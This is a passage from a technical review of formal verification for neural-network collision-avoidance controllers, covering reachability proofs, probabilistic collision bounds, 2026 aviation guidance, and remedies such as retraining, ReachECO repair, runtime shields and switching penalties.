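Teuber and colleagues did not check clear-of-conflict decisions, and their results omit the ninth network, which is used after a clear of conflict. Jeannin and colleagues had made the same exclusion. The exclusion is understandable because clear of conflict places no limit on what the pilot does next, but it leaves a large share of the decisions unchecked.

Earlier results suggest that this omission is serious. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, checked VerticalCAS networks of the same size. They called an advisory *safeable* if the pilot could follow it for one second and then still avoid an NMAC by following the strongest available reversal or strengthening. They then searched for states in which a network gives an unsafeable advisory even though a safeable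 one is available.

The earlier check found 3,957 such states in 42,032 queries, and in 2,605 of them, about two thirds, the network advised "clear of conflict". The "do not climb" network did so in 438 of 555 states, and the "do not descend" network in 249 of 449. Teuber and colleagues proved these two types of network safe, but their proof does not cover the fault that the earlier check found most often.

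The safeable criterion is also too strict. In some states, the region where a climb is unsafe meets the region where a descent is unsafe at a single point. A network satisfies the criterion only if it switches from climb to descend at exactly that point. Julian and colleagues expect no network to do this everywhere, and suggested checking only states in which at least two advisories are safeable. Finer approximations of the boundaries did not change the number of counterexamples, so these are real decisions of the networks, but this does not show whether they are dangerous in flight.

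Irfan and colleagues found something similar with ACAS sXu. They sampled boxes in which the table gives the same advisory at every point and measured how much of each box's volume the network got right. The median network got 99.66% right, but the worst got only 67%. The closed-loop proof still succeeded. An assessor should find out whether a verdict concerns single decisions or whole flights, because a controller can fail one test and pass the other.

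### How long the proof lasts

Bak and Tran's backward search has no fixed time limit. One of the collisions they found occurs 159 seconds after the start, and an analysis that followed the aircraft for only 150 seconds from the same start would have missed it.

Many other tools can prove safety only up to a time limit, which can be very short. Teuber and colleagues tested four reachability tools on the car problem, using just 0.009% of the states that their own method covers. Only NNV reached a result, and it proved safety for 0.1 seconds, the length of a single decision. The other three reached no verdict in any configuration tried.

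A bounded proof is still useful if the danger ends within the time it covers. In collision avoidance the danger may last longer, because two aircraft can stay close after the countdown reaches zero. The assessor should ask for a fixed point, an invariant or another argument that covers all later time. Without one, the proof should at least extend until the aircraft are moving apart and neither can turn back towards the other.

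### Weighing improbable failures

All the analyses so far give a yes-or-no answer, however improbable the failure. In *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) instead calculated an upper limit on the probability of an NMAC.

They use cells and a network verifier, as in the 2019 proof, and give every NMAC cell a probability of 1. For any other cell *c*, which here includes the previous advisory, they compute:

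$$P(c) = \max_{a \in A(c)} \sum_i p_i \max_{c' \in C_i(c,a)} P(c')$$

*A*(*c*) contains the advisories the network could give in cell *c*, *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that the aircraft accelerate in a particular way, and *C<sub>i</sub>*(*c*, *a*) contains the cells they could then reach. Each maximum is the worst case, so the true probability cannot be higher than the calculated one.

Suppose the network could advise either a climb or a descent in some cell, and each has three possible outcomes, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. After a climb, the worst cells for these outcomes have values of 0.01, 0 and 0.10, so the climb has a value of 0.025. After a descent, the worst cells have values of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.20, so the descent has a value of 0.053. The cell gets the higher value, 0.053, even if the network advises a descent in only one corner of it.

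Katz and colleagues modelled a pilot who responds one second late and accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time. The intruder accelerates up, down or not at all, with equal probability. A yes-or-no analysis would reject any controller with this pilot, because the pilot could in principle steer towards the intruder every second. But under the probabilistic model, the chance of ten wrong accelerations in a row is only one in ten million.

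With 40 seconds left, the probability of an NMAC is below 0.0605 from every starting state, and below 0.0473 when both aircraft start in level flight. The highest value occurs when both aircraft are descending fast, with the ownship at about 100 feet per second and the intruder, roughly 660 feet below it, at about 78 feet per second.

The risk of up to 6% applies to the worst start and to a pilot who is often wrong, so it is not comparable with a risk ratio averaged over ordinary traffic. Part of the 6% also comes from approximation. In a trial with the intruder descending at 90 feet per second, the first grid gave a useless limit of 1.0. Splitting the cells where it mattered most reduced this to 0.0268. The full analysis took about ten days on nine processor cores, and Katz and colleagues expect that more computing would lower the limit further.

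The pilot model is the weak point because it draws each second's acceleration independently, whereas a pilot who has misunderstood an advisory is likely to keep going the wrong way. If one pilot in a thousand did so for ten seconds, these ten-second errors would be ten thousand times as common as the model assumes. An assessor should therefore ask where the probabilities come from and whether errors can persist. Katz and colleagues include the previous advisory in the state so that the optimisation can penalise a reversal, but they don't limit the number of reversals. Their method could handle the single-reversal rule by adding the reversal count to each cell, as in the reachability analysis.

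### Rounding errors in the verifier

A proof can also fail because computers store most numbers with limited precision. Bak and Tran note that the resulting errors can make network verifiers unsound, meaning they may "prove" something false.

The danger from rounding errors depends on the margin between the scores. Near 10, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about a millionth apart, and a VerticalCAS network combines a few thousand such numbers. If a verifier shows that "climb" beats "descend" by at least 0.01 everywhere in a cell, rounding errors will hardly matter. If the margin is one ten-millionth, the true order could be reversed. The flight software may also add the numbers in a different order from the verifier and get a slightly different score.

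A simple precaution against rounding error in reachability analysis is to remove an advisory from a cell's set only if it loses by more than a threshold chosen well above the possible error. Some cells then keep extra advisories, but these can't invalidate the proof. Some verifiers can also round every bound in the cautious direction.

Bak and Tran avoid the problem for the network because they run it rather than bound its outputs. This works only if the aircraft's computer produces the same outputs. They still use ordinary arithmetic to compute where the aircraft could have been. They replay each suspected collision from the centre of its starting set because numerical problems can occur at the edges.

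### Between one second and the next

Julian and Kochenderfer's analysis checks the aircraft's positions once a second, so it could miss an intruder that cuts through the edge of the 500-foot circle between checks.

For HorizontalCAS, one can calculate how deep such a cut could be. The aircraft fly at 200 and 185 feet per second, so they close at no more than 385. In the worst case, the intruder is just outside the circle at both checks and crosses it in a straight line of 385 feet. Half of that line is 192.5 feet, and by Pythagoras the closest point is:

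$$\sqrt{500^2 - 192.5^2} \approx 461.5 \text{ feet}$$

The intruder can therefore get at most about 38.5 feet into the circle between checks. A turn of 3.5 degrees per second bends the ownship's path by less than 2 feet in that time, which hardly changes the result. The nominal proof guarantees a separation of 1,046 feet at every check, and the same calculation leaves about 1,028 feet between checks, so the time between checks doesn't compromise safety in this case.

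In VerticalCAS, the gap between checks can affect whether the proof rules out an NMAC. If the ownship is moving towards the intruder's altitude at one check and away from it at the next, it comes closest in between. With a constant acceleration *a*, the vertical distance can dip by up to *a*/8 below the smaller of the two checked values. In the loosest case that Julian and Kochenderfer proved safe, with δ = 5, the pilot can accelerate at up to 18.4 feet per second squared, so the dip can be up to 2.3 feet. This could reduce the proven separation of 101 feet to 98.7 feet, so strictly speaking the proof does not rule out an NMAC. It does rule one out with δ = 4, because the proven separation is 113 feet.

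Bak and Tran also check for collisions once a second, but in their analysis the aircraft can close at up to 2,400 feet per second. At that speed, an intruder could cross the 1,000-foot-wide circle between two checks. A missed collision is unlikely but possible, because their search allows for every starting distance, and a similar flight that started slightly earlier or later would probably have put the intruder inside the circle at a check. Bak and Tran point out that the analysis could cover continuous time if it enlarged the sets it starts from. The logic-based method doesn't have this gap, because its envelope proof covers the motion between decisions.

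### What aviation guidance asks for in 2026

Developers who follow traditional aviation software standards trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it. Nobody can do this for a network's parameters, so regulators and standards bodies have been working out what evidence to accept instead. In Europe, much of the guidance on this was still in draft in 2026.

In its first formal consultation on AI, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to bring the general framework into the rules for each area of aviation. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) still listed the third issue of its AI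 concept paper as "proposed".

A joint committee of EUROCAE and the engineering standards body SAE International has been writing a standard for developing and certifying aircraft systems that use machine learning. The draft was open for comment until mid-September 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025), and the target for publication is June 2026 (slides in SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). A supporting report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning has a target date of June 2027 (EUROCAE, *WG-114*, committee page). Those gaps matter less for VerticalCAS networks, which learn to copy a finished table, than for controllers that learn by trial and error.

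EASA's approach combines four kinds of evidence: an analysis of how trustworthy the system needs to be, assurance of the learned component, human factors, and measures to limit the remaining risk. For the learned component, EASA expects *learning assurance*, which is evidence that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the trained component works reliably on new inputs. EASA also commissioned MLEAP, a two-year research project, to find concrete ways of providing this evidence.

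A reachability proof could form part of the developer's safety evidence. The developer also has to define an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the component is meant to work, and an assessor can compare them with the proof's assumptions. For ACAS sXu, the score table covers 6 ownship speeds and 12 intruder speeds. The published proof covers one of these 72 combinations, so the developer would have to extend it to the others, provide different evidence for them, or restrict the system to the speeds in the proof.

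## Retraining, repairing or overriding the controller instead

A switching penalty limits how often a network may change its advice, so it helps only if those changes caused the failure. A developer can also retrain the network, repair the individual decisions that lead to the failure, or add a *shield*, a separate component that checks each command at run time and may replace it.

### Retraining with a lower cost of alerting

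Julian and Kochenderfer retrained HorizontalCAS's networks with a lower penalty for alerting so that the system would tolerate turn rates that deviate by up to 0.2 degrees per second. For example, suppose an alert cuts the chance of an NMAC from 0.5% to 0.1% in some state. If the penalty is 1 for an NMAC and 0.01 for an alert, the system stays silent. If the penalty for an alert is only 0.003, the total expected penalty is 0.004 with an alert and 0.005 without one, so the system alerts. The lower penalty therefore makes the system alert in more states.

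Julian and Kochenderfer write that the new networks alert more often, but they don't say how much more. Someone would have to simulate ordinary traffic to find out whether pilots would tolerate the extra alerts.

Retraining is slow because nothing carries over from the old proof. Computing a new score table takes a few minutes, and training takes about 15 minutes for each of the 40 networks, or ten hours if they are trained one after another. The verifier then has to repeat all its queries, which takes another 227 CPU-hours. If the proof still fails, the developer has to pick another alerting cost and start over.

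Retraining can also create failures in states where the old network was safe. A network has far fewer parameters than the reachability analysis has cells, so training cannot set the advice for one cell without affecting others.

In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) tested retraining on a controller that makes a car follow another car. They retrained the same network in five separate runs of 200,000 steps, with a reward for keeping its distance from the car ahead. Overall performance fell sharply in some runs, and all five networks still crashed in simulation from starting points where braking could have prevented the collision.

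### Why blocking the last action is too late

A cheaper idea is to leave the controller alone and block any action that would cause a collision before the next decision. Suppose a car drives towards a wall at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. To stop, it needs:

$$\frac{v^2}{2b} = \frac{20^2}{2 \times 5} = 40 \text{ metres}$$

The car's controller makes one decision a second and never brakes. When the car is 30 metres from the wall, the blocking rule lets it keep its speed, because it will still be 10 metres away a second later. At 10 metres the rule makes the car brake, but it still hits the wall at 17 metres per second. Braking at 30 metres would only have reduced the impact speed to 10 metres per second. The decisive mistake was failing to brake earlier, while the car was still more than 40 metres from the wall.

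Kresse and colleagues use the term *losing set* for the states from which nothing can prevent a failure. For the car at 20 metres per second, it contains every distance below 40 metres. A remedy has to keep the car out of this whole set. A formula gives the set's boundary for the car, but for many systems nobody can compute the boundary exactly.

### Repairing single cells with ReachECO

Kresse and colleagues' repair method, ReachECO, uses the failed reachability analysis to find how early the controller has to act differently. It works on controllers that divide the state space into a finite grid and assign one action to each cell.

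1. **Run forward.** Starting from the permitted states, the method computes which boxes of states the system can reach after each decision. It also checks the motion between decisions. It stops at any box from which the controller's action leads to a failure or into the part of the losing set found so far.
2. **Search backward.** It tries other actions from the failing box. If none works, it goes back one decision and looks for a safe sequence that is one decision longer. It repeats this until it finds one or reaches the start.
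3. **Collect constraints.** Each successful search yields a constraint, which lists all the safe choices found from that box onwards.
4. **Resolve conflicts.** A solver looks for one action per cell that satisfies all the constraints together and stays close to the original controller. If there is none, the method takes some of the conflicting constraints back to an earlier decision and searches again.
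5. **Patch and verify again.** It changes only the cells that need a new action, then resumes the forward analysis from the earliest decision the changes could affect.

In the wall example, suppose the car passes the points 70, 50, 30 and 10 metres from the wall. The forward analysis finds the crash at 10 metres. Braking there fails, so the search goes back to 30 metres and looks for two safe seconds, but braking fails there too. At 50 metres it needs three safe seconds, and braking works. After those three seconds the car is 12.5 metres from the wall and moving at 5 metres per second. The forward analysis continues from there and triggers another repair if the original controller would let the car roll into the wall.

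Conflicts arise because a cell can have only one action. One box in a cell may be safe only if the car steers left, and another box in the same cell only if it steers right. The solver may find that the car can avoid one of the boxes by steering differently a step earlier.

Any repaired controller that ReachECO returns has passed the reachability analysis, either up to a time limit or, if the analysis reaches a fixed point, for all time. If the solver finds a joint solution whenever there is one, the method always terminates, and it finds a repair if one exists that passes the same conservative checks and uses actions the search tries. Otherwise it may return "unknown".

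The drawback is that the backward search grows quickly with depth. With 11 possible actions, a search 11 decisions deep has up to 285 billion sequences to consider. Kresse and colleagues reduce the work by recording losing states as the search finds them. On a small version of the car-following task, this cut the average time from 163 to 29 seconds, and supplying the exact losing set cut it to 3 seconds.

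### Three benchmarks

In the full car-following task, called adaptive cruise control, the car ahead drives at constant speed and the controller makes ten decisions a second. Kresse and colleagues trained five controllers, which crashed in 12% to 33% of simulated runs. ReachECO repaired all five, and each proof reached a fixed point. The average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861, but the reward includes a 2,000-point penalty for a crash, so the repairs may still have affected comfort.

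The table compares the methods on this task. The last column gives the share of states in which the controller's output changed at all.

| Method | Given the losing set | Proved safe | Time | States changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | yes | yes | 2 s | 8.2% |
| ReachECO, trying only full braking | no | yes | 19 s | 12.6% |
| Retraining on counterexamples, same controllers | yes | yes | 25 s | 96.9% |
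| Retraining on counterexamples, ReLU networks | yes | yes | 29 min | 47.8% |
| Local patches to a ReLU network | yes | no | 88 s | 1.2% |
| Retraining with a reward for distance, ReLU networks | no | no | 47 s | 41.4% |

Retraining on counterexamples led to a proof here. It changed the output in far more states than ReachECO did, but for the ReLU networks most of the changes were small. Averaged over all states, the output moved by 0.036 on a scale from −1 to 1, the same as with ReachECO. The local patches changed the output in the fewest states, partly because the network they were applied to was safer to begin with, but the verifier could not handle the patched network.

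In the docking benchmark, a spacecraft must stay below a speed limit that falls as it approaches its target. ReachECO proved three controllers safe until docking, in 15 to 65 minutes each. The proofs covered more than 850 steps, from a larger set of starting states than the one that no tool could fully verify in a 2025 competition. One controller needed no changes, and another needed changes in five cells. The third had broken the speed limit in about a quarter of simulated runs, and ReachECO changed 3,309 of its cells, less than a thousandth of one percent.

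In the last benchmark, a car steers around two obstacles. The original controller was safe in 1,000 simulated runs, but the reachability analysis found a possible collision after three decisions. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the proof then succeeded. Simulated runs almost never enter some of those cells. Kresse and colleagues note that the repair may have removed a rare failure or only a spurious counterexample. Repairing a controller this way may therefore change decisions that were already safe.

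VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS do not meet ReachECO's main condition, because their networks can give several advisories within one cell. Bak and Tran's rounded controllers come closer, since each of their networks gives one command per cell. ReachECO would also have to treat the previous advisory as part of the cell, along with other recent advisories if the pilot responds with a delay. The three benchmarks have no pilot delay or sensor error, so they don't show how well ReachECO works under the conditions that made the VerticalCAS proof fail.

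### Shields before and after the controller's choice

A shield does not change the controller. Its designer computes in advance which actions are safe in each cell, using only a model of the motion. Let *S*<sub>0</sub> contain every cell without a collision, and let *N*(*c*, *a*) again be the region reachable from cell *c* in one step under action *a*. The designer then removes cells step by step:

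$$S_{k+1} = \{c \in S_k : N(c,a) \subseteq S_k \text{ for at least one action } a\}$$

For the car at 20 metres per second, the first step removes all distances below 17.5 metres, because from there the car hits the wall within a second even if it brakes. The next three steps raise this limit to 30, 37.5 and 40 metres, where it stays. The remaining cells form the complement of the losing set, apart from rounding to whole cells. The shield allows only actions that are certain to keep the system in these cells.

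Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, describe placing a shield either before or after the controller. A *preemptive* shield gives the controller a list of safe actions to choose from. A *post-posed* shield checks the controller's choice and replaces it if it is unsafe. The controller can also submit a ranking of actions, and the shield then picks the highest-ranked safe one. A network that scores every advisory, as VerticalCAS does, already provides such a ranking.

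The safety proof concerns only the shield and the model of the motion, so a developer can retrain or replace the controller without repeating the proof, and can shield a controller whose parameters are secret. The proof holds only if the system starts in one of the remaining cells.

A shield can make a controller perform worse, particularly if the controller learned without it. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) measured this on another cruise-control task, in which a car should follow the one ahead as closely as possible. They compared four ways for the shield to choose among several safe actions, and also trained a controller with the shield already in place.

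| Configuration | Cost | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among safe actions | 11,371 | 13.5 |
| Choice that minimises interventions | 11,791 | 11.4 |
| Choice that minimises cost | 10,768 | 17.4 |
| Safe action the controller rates highest | 11,493 | 14.6 |
| Controller trained with the shield | 6,912 | not applicable |

Minimising cost instead of interventions lowers the cost by 9% but raises the number of interventions by about half. A likely reason is that the lowest-cost override keeps the car close to the one ahead, where the shield soon has to intervene again. Frequent interventions could give a pilot contradictory advice, so having fewer of them may be worth the higher cost.

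Training with the shield matters much more than the choice of override, since it lowers the cost by 39% compared with random choice. A controller trained without the shield may depend on actions the shield forbids. Developers get this benefit only if they can retrain the controller.

Brorholt and colleagues tested their shields on random behaviour but did not prove them safe. They built each shield by simulating every action from a few points in each grid cell to find its possible outcomes. In the cruise control tests they saw no crashes, which gives 99% confidence that at least 99.9995% of runs are safe. On a simpler bouncing-ball task, one shield built from two points per dimension allowed an unsafe run. A shield built with the reachability tool JuliaReach is safe by construction, but building one for the ball took 41 hours, compared with 19 minutes for a sampled shield on the same grid.

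### Shields that adapt while running

A fixed shield has to allow for the worst case of anything its designer did not know. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes shields that become less restrictive as they learn more about the system. In one example, a train's actual acceleration is θ*u* + φ, where *u* is the commanded acceleration and θ and φ are unknown. The shield starts with cautious bounds on θ and φ and narrows them as it measures how the train responds.

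Suppose, with invented numbers, that a train at 20 metres per second commands braking of 5 metres per second squared. If θ is known only to be at least 0.8 and φ at most 0.5, the train is guaranteed braking of 0.8 × 5 − 0.5 = 3.5, and the shield must allow 57 metres for stopping. If measurements later show that θ is at least 0.95 and φ at most 0.25, the guaranteed braking rises to 4.5 and the distance falls to 44 metres. The designer proves the braking rule once, for all values of the bounds. The guarantee is probabilistic, because noisy measurements may occasionally produce a wrong bound.

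In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) consider a robot that discovers obstacles as it moves. With 20 possible obstacles, preparing a shield for every combination would take over a million, so they prepare one for each obstacle and combine the relevant ones at run time.

Keeping only the actions that all these shields allow can leave the robot with no action in some positions. For example, the shield for one obstacle may allow only a left turn while the shield for another allows only a right turn. The method removes such dead ends, then any position from which the robot could not avoid them, and so on. The shield treats an area as unsafe until the robot has seen it.

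Preparing the shields took minutes, and adapting them took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per step. A system that advises pilots once a second would need the faster end of that range. Computing a new shield each time was up to five times slower than adapting one. Corsi and colleagues use the safe action closest to the controller's original action, but note that choosing the best replacement is still an open problem.

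The closest relative of a switching penalty among these methods is the shield in Anand, Nayak and colleagues' *Follow the STARs* (2025). It works on controllers that choose actions at random with certain probabilities. The shield sets the probability of an unsafe action to zero. For an action the system should eventually stop using, it counts how often the system has used it and lowers the probability μ(*a*) accordingly:

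$$\mu''(a) = \mu(a) - \gamma \cdot \text{count}(a)$$

The shield then sets negative values to zero and rescales the rest. If an action has a probability of 0.3 and γ is 0.05, its probability falls to zero after six uses. In the same way, the shield raises the probability of actions the system has left unused for too long.

An operator can change γ while the system runs. In tests on 383 simulated grids, a higher γ made a robot visit its required area more often but left its reward further below the best possible. If reversals were treated as actions to phase out, the guarantee would be only that they eventually stop, which could be too late for an aircraft 40 seconds from an intruder.

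### Do switching penalties look ahead?

A switching penalty applies when the advice changes, which may be long before a collision, so it can prevent a dangerous series of decisions while there is still time. But the single-reversal rule depends only on past advisories, so it blocks a second reversal whether that reversal would cause an NMAC or prevent one. The objection to blocking the last action therefore applies in part, because the rule can keep the ownship on a course that leads into the losing set.

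The reachability analysis makes up for this by checking afterwards that the rule is safe, but only within the assumptions of the proof.

An example from Alshiekh and colleagues shows how a shield can account for a limit on switching. A tank holds 100 litres, and its inlet valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. Water can flow in at up to 2 litres a second, so opening the valve can add 6 litres before it may close again. The shield therefore forbids opening it above 93 litres. A timer that only enforced the three-second wait would let the controller open the valve at 97 litres, then keep it open even if the tank overflowed.

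A shield for VerticalCAS could plan in the same way if its state included the reversal count. It would then allow the first reversal only where the ownship could stay safe without another. But the shield would be hard to store. If the pilot responds at once, one yes-or-no mark for each combination of the 653,600 cells and nine advisories takes about 0.7 MB, seven times as much as the networks. A three-second delay multiplies this by 729, the number of possible histories, and the reversal count can double it again, to about 1.1 GB. Without compression, the shield would be almost as large as the 1.22 GB table that the networks were meant to replace.

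### Choosing a remedy

Before choosing a remedy, the developer should check that the counterexample is not spurious, since a spurious one may need no remedy, and that some action could have prevented the failure. If no action could have, as when a faster intruder chases the system, the operator has to restrict where or how the system flies.

| Remedy | Type of failure it suits | Access to the controller | Proof needed | Side effects |
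|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching penalty | Repeated changes of decision | Its scores or commands at run time | New reachability analysis that includes the memory state; a hard rule that keeps the previous advisory can reuse the verifier's answers | Blocks some switches the system needs |
| Retraining | Decisions that come too late or leave too little margin in many states | The training process | Complete new proof | More alerts if alerting is cheaper; possible new failures elsewhere |
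| Repair with ReachECO | Wrong actions in a limited number of cells | The action in each cell, and a way to change it | Included in the repair | May change safe decisions because of approximation errors |
| Shield added after training | Any failure that an earlier action could prevent | Only its commands | Proof of the shield against a model of the motion | Interventions at run time, worse performance, extra storage |
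| Training with a shield | The same, if performance matters | The training process | The same proof, with the shield still in place during use | New training; extra storage |

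## Applying switching penalties to other learned controllers

The single-reversal rule is not specific to aircraft, so a designer could put the same kind of limit on the controller of a traffic light, a heating system or a delivery robot and check it with the same reachability analysis. Whether the limit makes the controller safer depends on five conditions.

| Condition | Why the method needs it | A controller that lacks it |
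|---|---|---|
| The controller scores a finite set of decisions | The penalty changes individual scores, and the verifier checks the decisions one by one | A network that outputs a steering angle |
| Changes of decision cause the failure | The penalty prevents nothing else | A car that always brakes too late |
| The rule needs little memory | Each extra memory value lengthens the list of cells | A rule that depends on all of the last 20 decisions |
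| The motion has firm limits | The analysis must enclose every possible next state | A drone in gusts of unlimited strength |
| Keeping the present decision is safe | The penalty makes the controller keep it | A weak car that has to rock its way out of a valley |

The last condition is the easiest to overlook. VerticalCAS meets it if enough time is left, because holding either a climb or a descent eventually takes the ownship away from a level intruder. A designer can check the condition for any controller without querying the network. For each decision *d*, start with all the safe cells and repeatedly remove those from which *d* could lead out of the set:

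$$H_{k+1}(d) = \{c \in H_k(d) : N(c,d) \subseteq H_k(d)\}$$

When the set stops shrinking, it contains the cells from which the system can safely hold *d* forever. For example, the car that approaches a wall at 20 metres per second needs 40 metres to stop, so holding the brake is safe from 40 metres or more. Holding the speed is never safe, because the car eventually reaches the wall. A penalty on releasing the brake would therefore be harmless, but the same penalty on starting to brake could cause a crash. The check is stricter than necessary for a rule that bans only reversals, because the controller may still strengthen its decision.

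### Steps for adapting the method

1. Replay a failing run and count the changes of decision. Then replay it several times, freezing the decision at a different moment each time. If no freeze prevents the failure, a switching penalty probably won't either.
2. Define which changes count as a switch, and what the memory keeps while the controller gives a neutral decision such as clear of conflict.
3. Compute the holdable cells for each decision, and compare them with the cells in which the penalty could take effect.
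4. Choose the smallest memory that can express the rule. With 100,000 cells and four decisions, a list that records the last decision has 400,000 entries. A yes-or-no record of one earlier switch doubles that, whereas a timer that counts from 0 to 30 raises it to over 12 million.
5. Choose between a ban and a finite penalty. A ban that keeps the previous decision only filters decisions the verifier has already found. A finite penalty needs new queries, with the penalty built into the biases of the network's last layer.
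6. Run the reachability analysis with the memory in the state, first under nominal assumptions and then with realistic delays and sensor errors.
7. Simulate ordinary operation with and without the penalty, and examine every run whose outcome changed.

If the controller has a task, the analysis must also show that the controller still completes it with the penalty applied, because a penalty can keep a system safe by stopping it from making progress.

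### A car that has to change direction

The underpowered car that Julian and Kochenderfer used to test their method shows this failure. The car's position *p* runs from −1.2 to the goal at 0.6. At each step the controller pushes left (*u* = −1), coasts (0) or pushes right (1), and the position and speed change as follows, where δ is a disturbance:

$$p \leftarrow p + v, \qquad v \leftarrow v + 0.0015\,(u+\delta) - 0.0025\cos(3p)$$

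The valley floor is at *p* = −0.52 and the hilltop is at 0.52. On the steepest part of the slope, the engine's push of 0.0015 is weaker than gravity's pull of 0.0025, so the car needs a run-up from the left slope.

Julian and Kochenderfer computed a score table with a one-point penalty for every step before the goal, and trained a network that picks the table's action 97.8% of the time. The network rarely, if ever, lets the car coast. The analysis had to show that the car always leaves the cells outside the goal, whereas for VerticalCAS it had to show that the aircraft never enter certain cells. The list of cells the car could be in therefore began with all 341,523 and shrank until only states at the goal remained, which proves that the car reaches the goal from every start. The proof still held when the disturbance could cancel up to a quarter of the engine's push. It needed especially small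 cells around *p* = 0.4, where the engine's push is only slightly stronger than the pull of the slope.

An energy calculation shows how many changes of direction the car needs. Treating the motion as continuous and leaving out the disturbance, the car's energy is:

$$E = \frac{v^2}{2} + \frac{0.0025}{3}\sin(3p)$$

A push in the direction of travel adds 0.0015 to the car's energy for each unit of distance, and a push against it removes the same amount. Gravity is stronger than the push up to the critical point, *p* = 0.31, and weaker beyond it. The table compares the energy a car needs to reach that point with the energy a constant push to the right supplies.

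| Car starts at rest at | Energy needed | Energy supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.52 (valley floor) | 0.00150 | 0.00125 | Rolls back |
| −1.00 | 0.00079 | 0.00196 | Reaches the goal |
| −1.20 (left limit) | 0.00030 | 0.00226 | Reaches the goal |

If the controller starts by pushing right from the valley floor, the car stops at a position of about −0.05. Following the published equation step by step gives −0.01, because moving in whole steps adds a little energy. The controller then pushes left until the car reaches the left limit, and pushes right again to carry it over the hill, so it changes the direction of its push twice.

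A ban on the second change forces the controller to keep pushing left. That push works against the car whenever it rolls right, so the car can't get back past the point where it first turned round, and it rocks on the left side of the valley forever. Changing direction at a different moment doesn't help, because the car then has even less energy.

A car that pushes left first gets to about −1.00 and needs only one change, so the same ban does it no harm. The rule's effect therefore depends on which way the controller pushed before the rule applied. An analysis that included the count of changes would reveal the problem, because valley cells where the car had already used its change would never leave the list.

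Allowing two changes would free the car in this example, but the number it needs grows with the disturbance. If the disturbance always cancels half the engine's push, even a car that pushes left first needs three changes. A limit high enough for the worst case would restrict the controller very little.

### A traffic light that pays for overriding

Some systems carry a charge that resembles a switching penalty but measures something else. Pranger, Bloem and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty*, designed a shield for traffic lights. The controller proposes a green light for either the north-south or the east-west direction, and the shield may replace the proposal. Let *n*, *s*, *e* and *w* be the numbers of cars waiting on the four roads. The shield minimises the long-run average of two equally weighted costs:

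$$c_1 = \big|\max(n,s) - \max(e,w)\big|, \qquad c_2 = \begin{cases} 5,\ 7 \text{ or } 9 & \text{if the shield changes the proposal} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The first cost is |3 − 9| = 6 when three cars are waiting in the north, one in the south, nine in the east and two in the west. The second is a fixed penalty for overriding the controller, for which Pranger and colleagues tried three values.

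A switching penalty would compare the new light with the previous one. The override charge compares it with the controller's proposal, so the two can point in opposite directions. Suppose north-south is green now:

| Controller proposes | Shield issues | Override charge | Switching charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| North-south | North-south | no | no |
| North-south | East-west | yes | yes |
| East-west | East-west | no | yes |
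| East-west | North-south | yes | no |

If the controller keeps switching its choice of light, the penalty for overriding it makes the shield less likely to stop it. The shield cannot penalize switching itself, because its state includes the four queues and the controller's proposal but not the current light. Adding the light would double the number of states, from about 29,300 to 58,600 for queues of up to ten cars. This would be practical, since Pranger and colleagues computed a shield for queues of up to 30 cars, with 1.8 million states, in about 15 seconds.

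The shield observes traffic to estimate how the queues change, and it recomputes its decisions every 500 seconds. At first it counts at most three cars per road, so it treats a queue of twelve as a queue of three. It raises this limit when it observes longer queues.

In the first test, a controller gave each direction 20 seconds of green. After 500 seconds, the share of cars arriving on one road rose to 65%, and waiting times rose sharply. All three shields eventually cut the total waiting time by orders of magnitude. The shields with higher penalties began to intervene later, because an imbalance of at most three cars did not justify the penalty. Once the shields counted long queues properly, all three intervened equally often and performed equally well.

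The shields achieved similar gains at six junctions in a simulation of Helsinki, after the researchers blocked part of a highway. When the researchers changed the objective to balance the waiting times of buses, buses waited less and other traffic waited longer. These results are all measured, and the fixed-time controller in the first test was easy to beat. The shield's decisions are optimal for its estimated model, but they have not been proven optimal for real traffic.

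A more recent design, *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026), also penalizes overriding the controller. It estimates how much later correction a command will require, and may correct a harmless-looking command to avoid larger corrections later. The safety condition stays a hard constraint, so an error in the learned estimate can't make the filter pick a command that violates it. But this penalty doesn't limit how often the controller changes its commands, either.

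### Penalties on changes in continuous commands

A network that outputs a throttle setting or a steering angle changes its command slightly at almost every step, so counting changes is pointless. Researchers penalise the size of the change instead, usually during training. Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2026), in *Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared three such penalties. If *a<sub>t</sub>* is the command at step *t*, the penalties are a constant times the square of one of these differences:

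$$a_t - a_{t-1}, \qquad a_t - 2a_{t-1} + a_{t-2}, \qquad a_t - 3a_{t-1} + 3a_{t-2} - a_{t-3}$$

The first, second and third differences penalize steady change and oscillation differently. For the commands 0, 1, 2, 3, the squared differences at the last step are 1, 0 and 0. For 0, 1, 0, 1, they are 1, 4 and 16. The first penalty is the same for a smooth ramp and rapid alternation, while the third is zero for the ramp and large for the alternation.

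The network receives the last three commands as extra inputs, and this memory replaces the reversal count. The table shows results for a simulated running robot and a simulated lunar lander, averaged over five training runs. Jerkiness is the standard deviation of the third difference.

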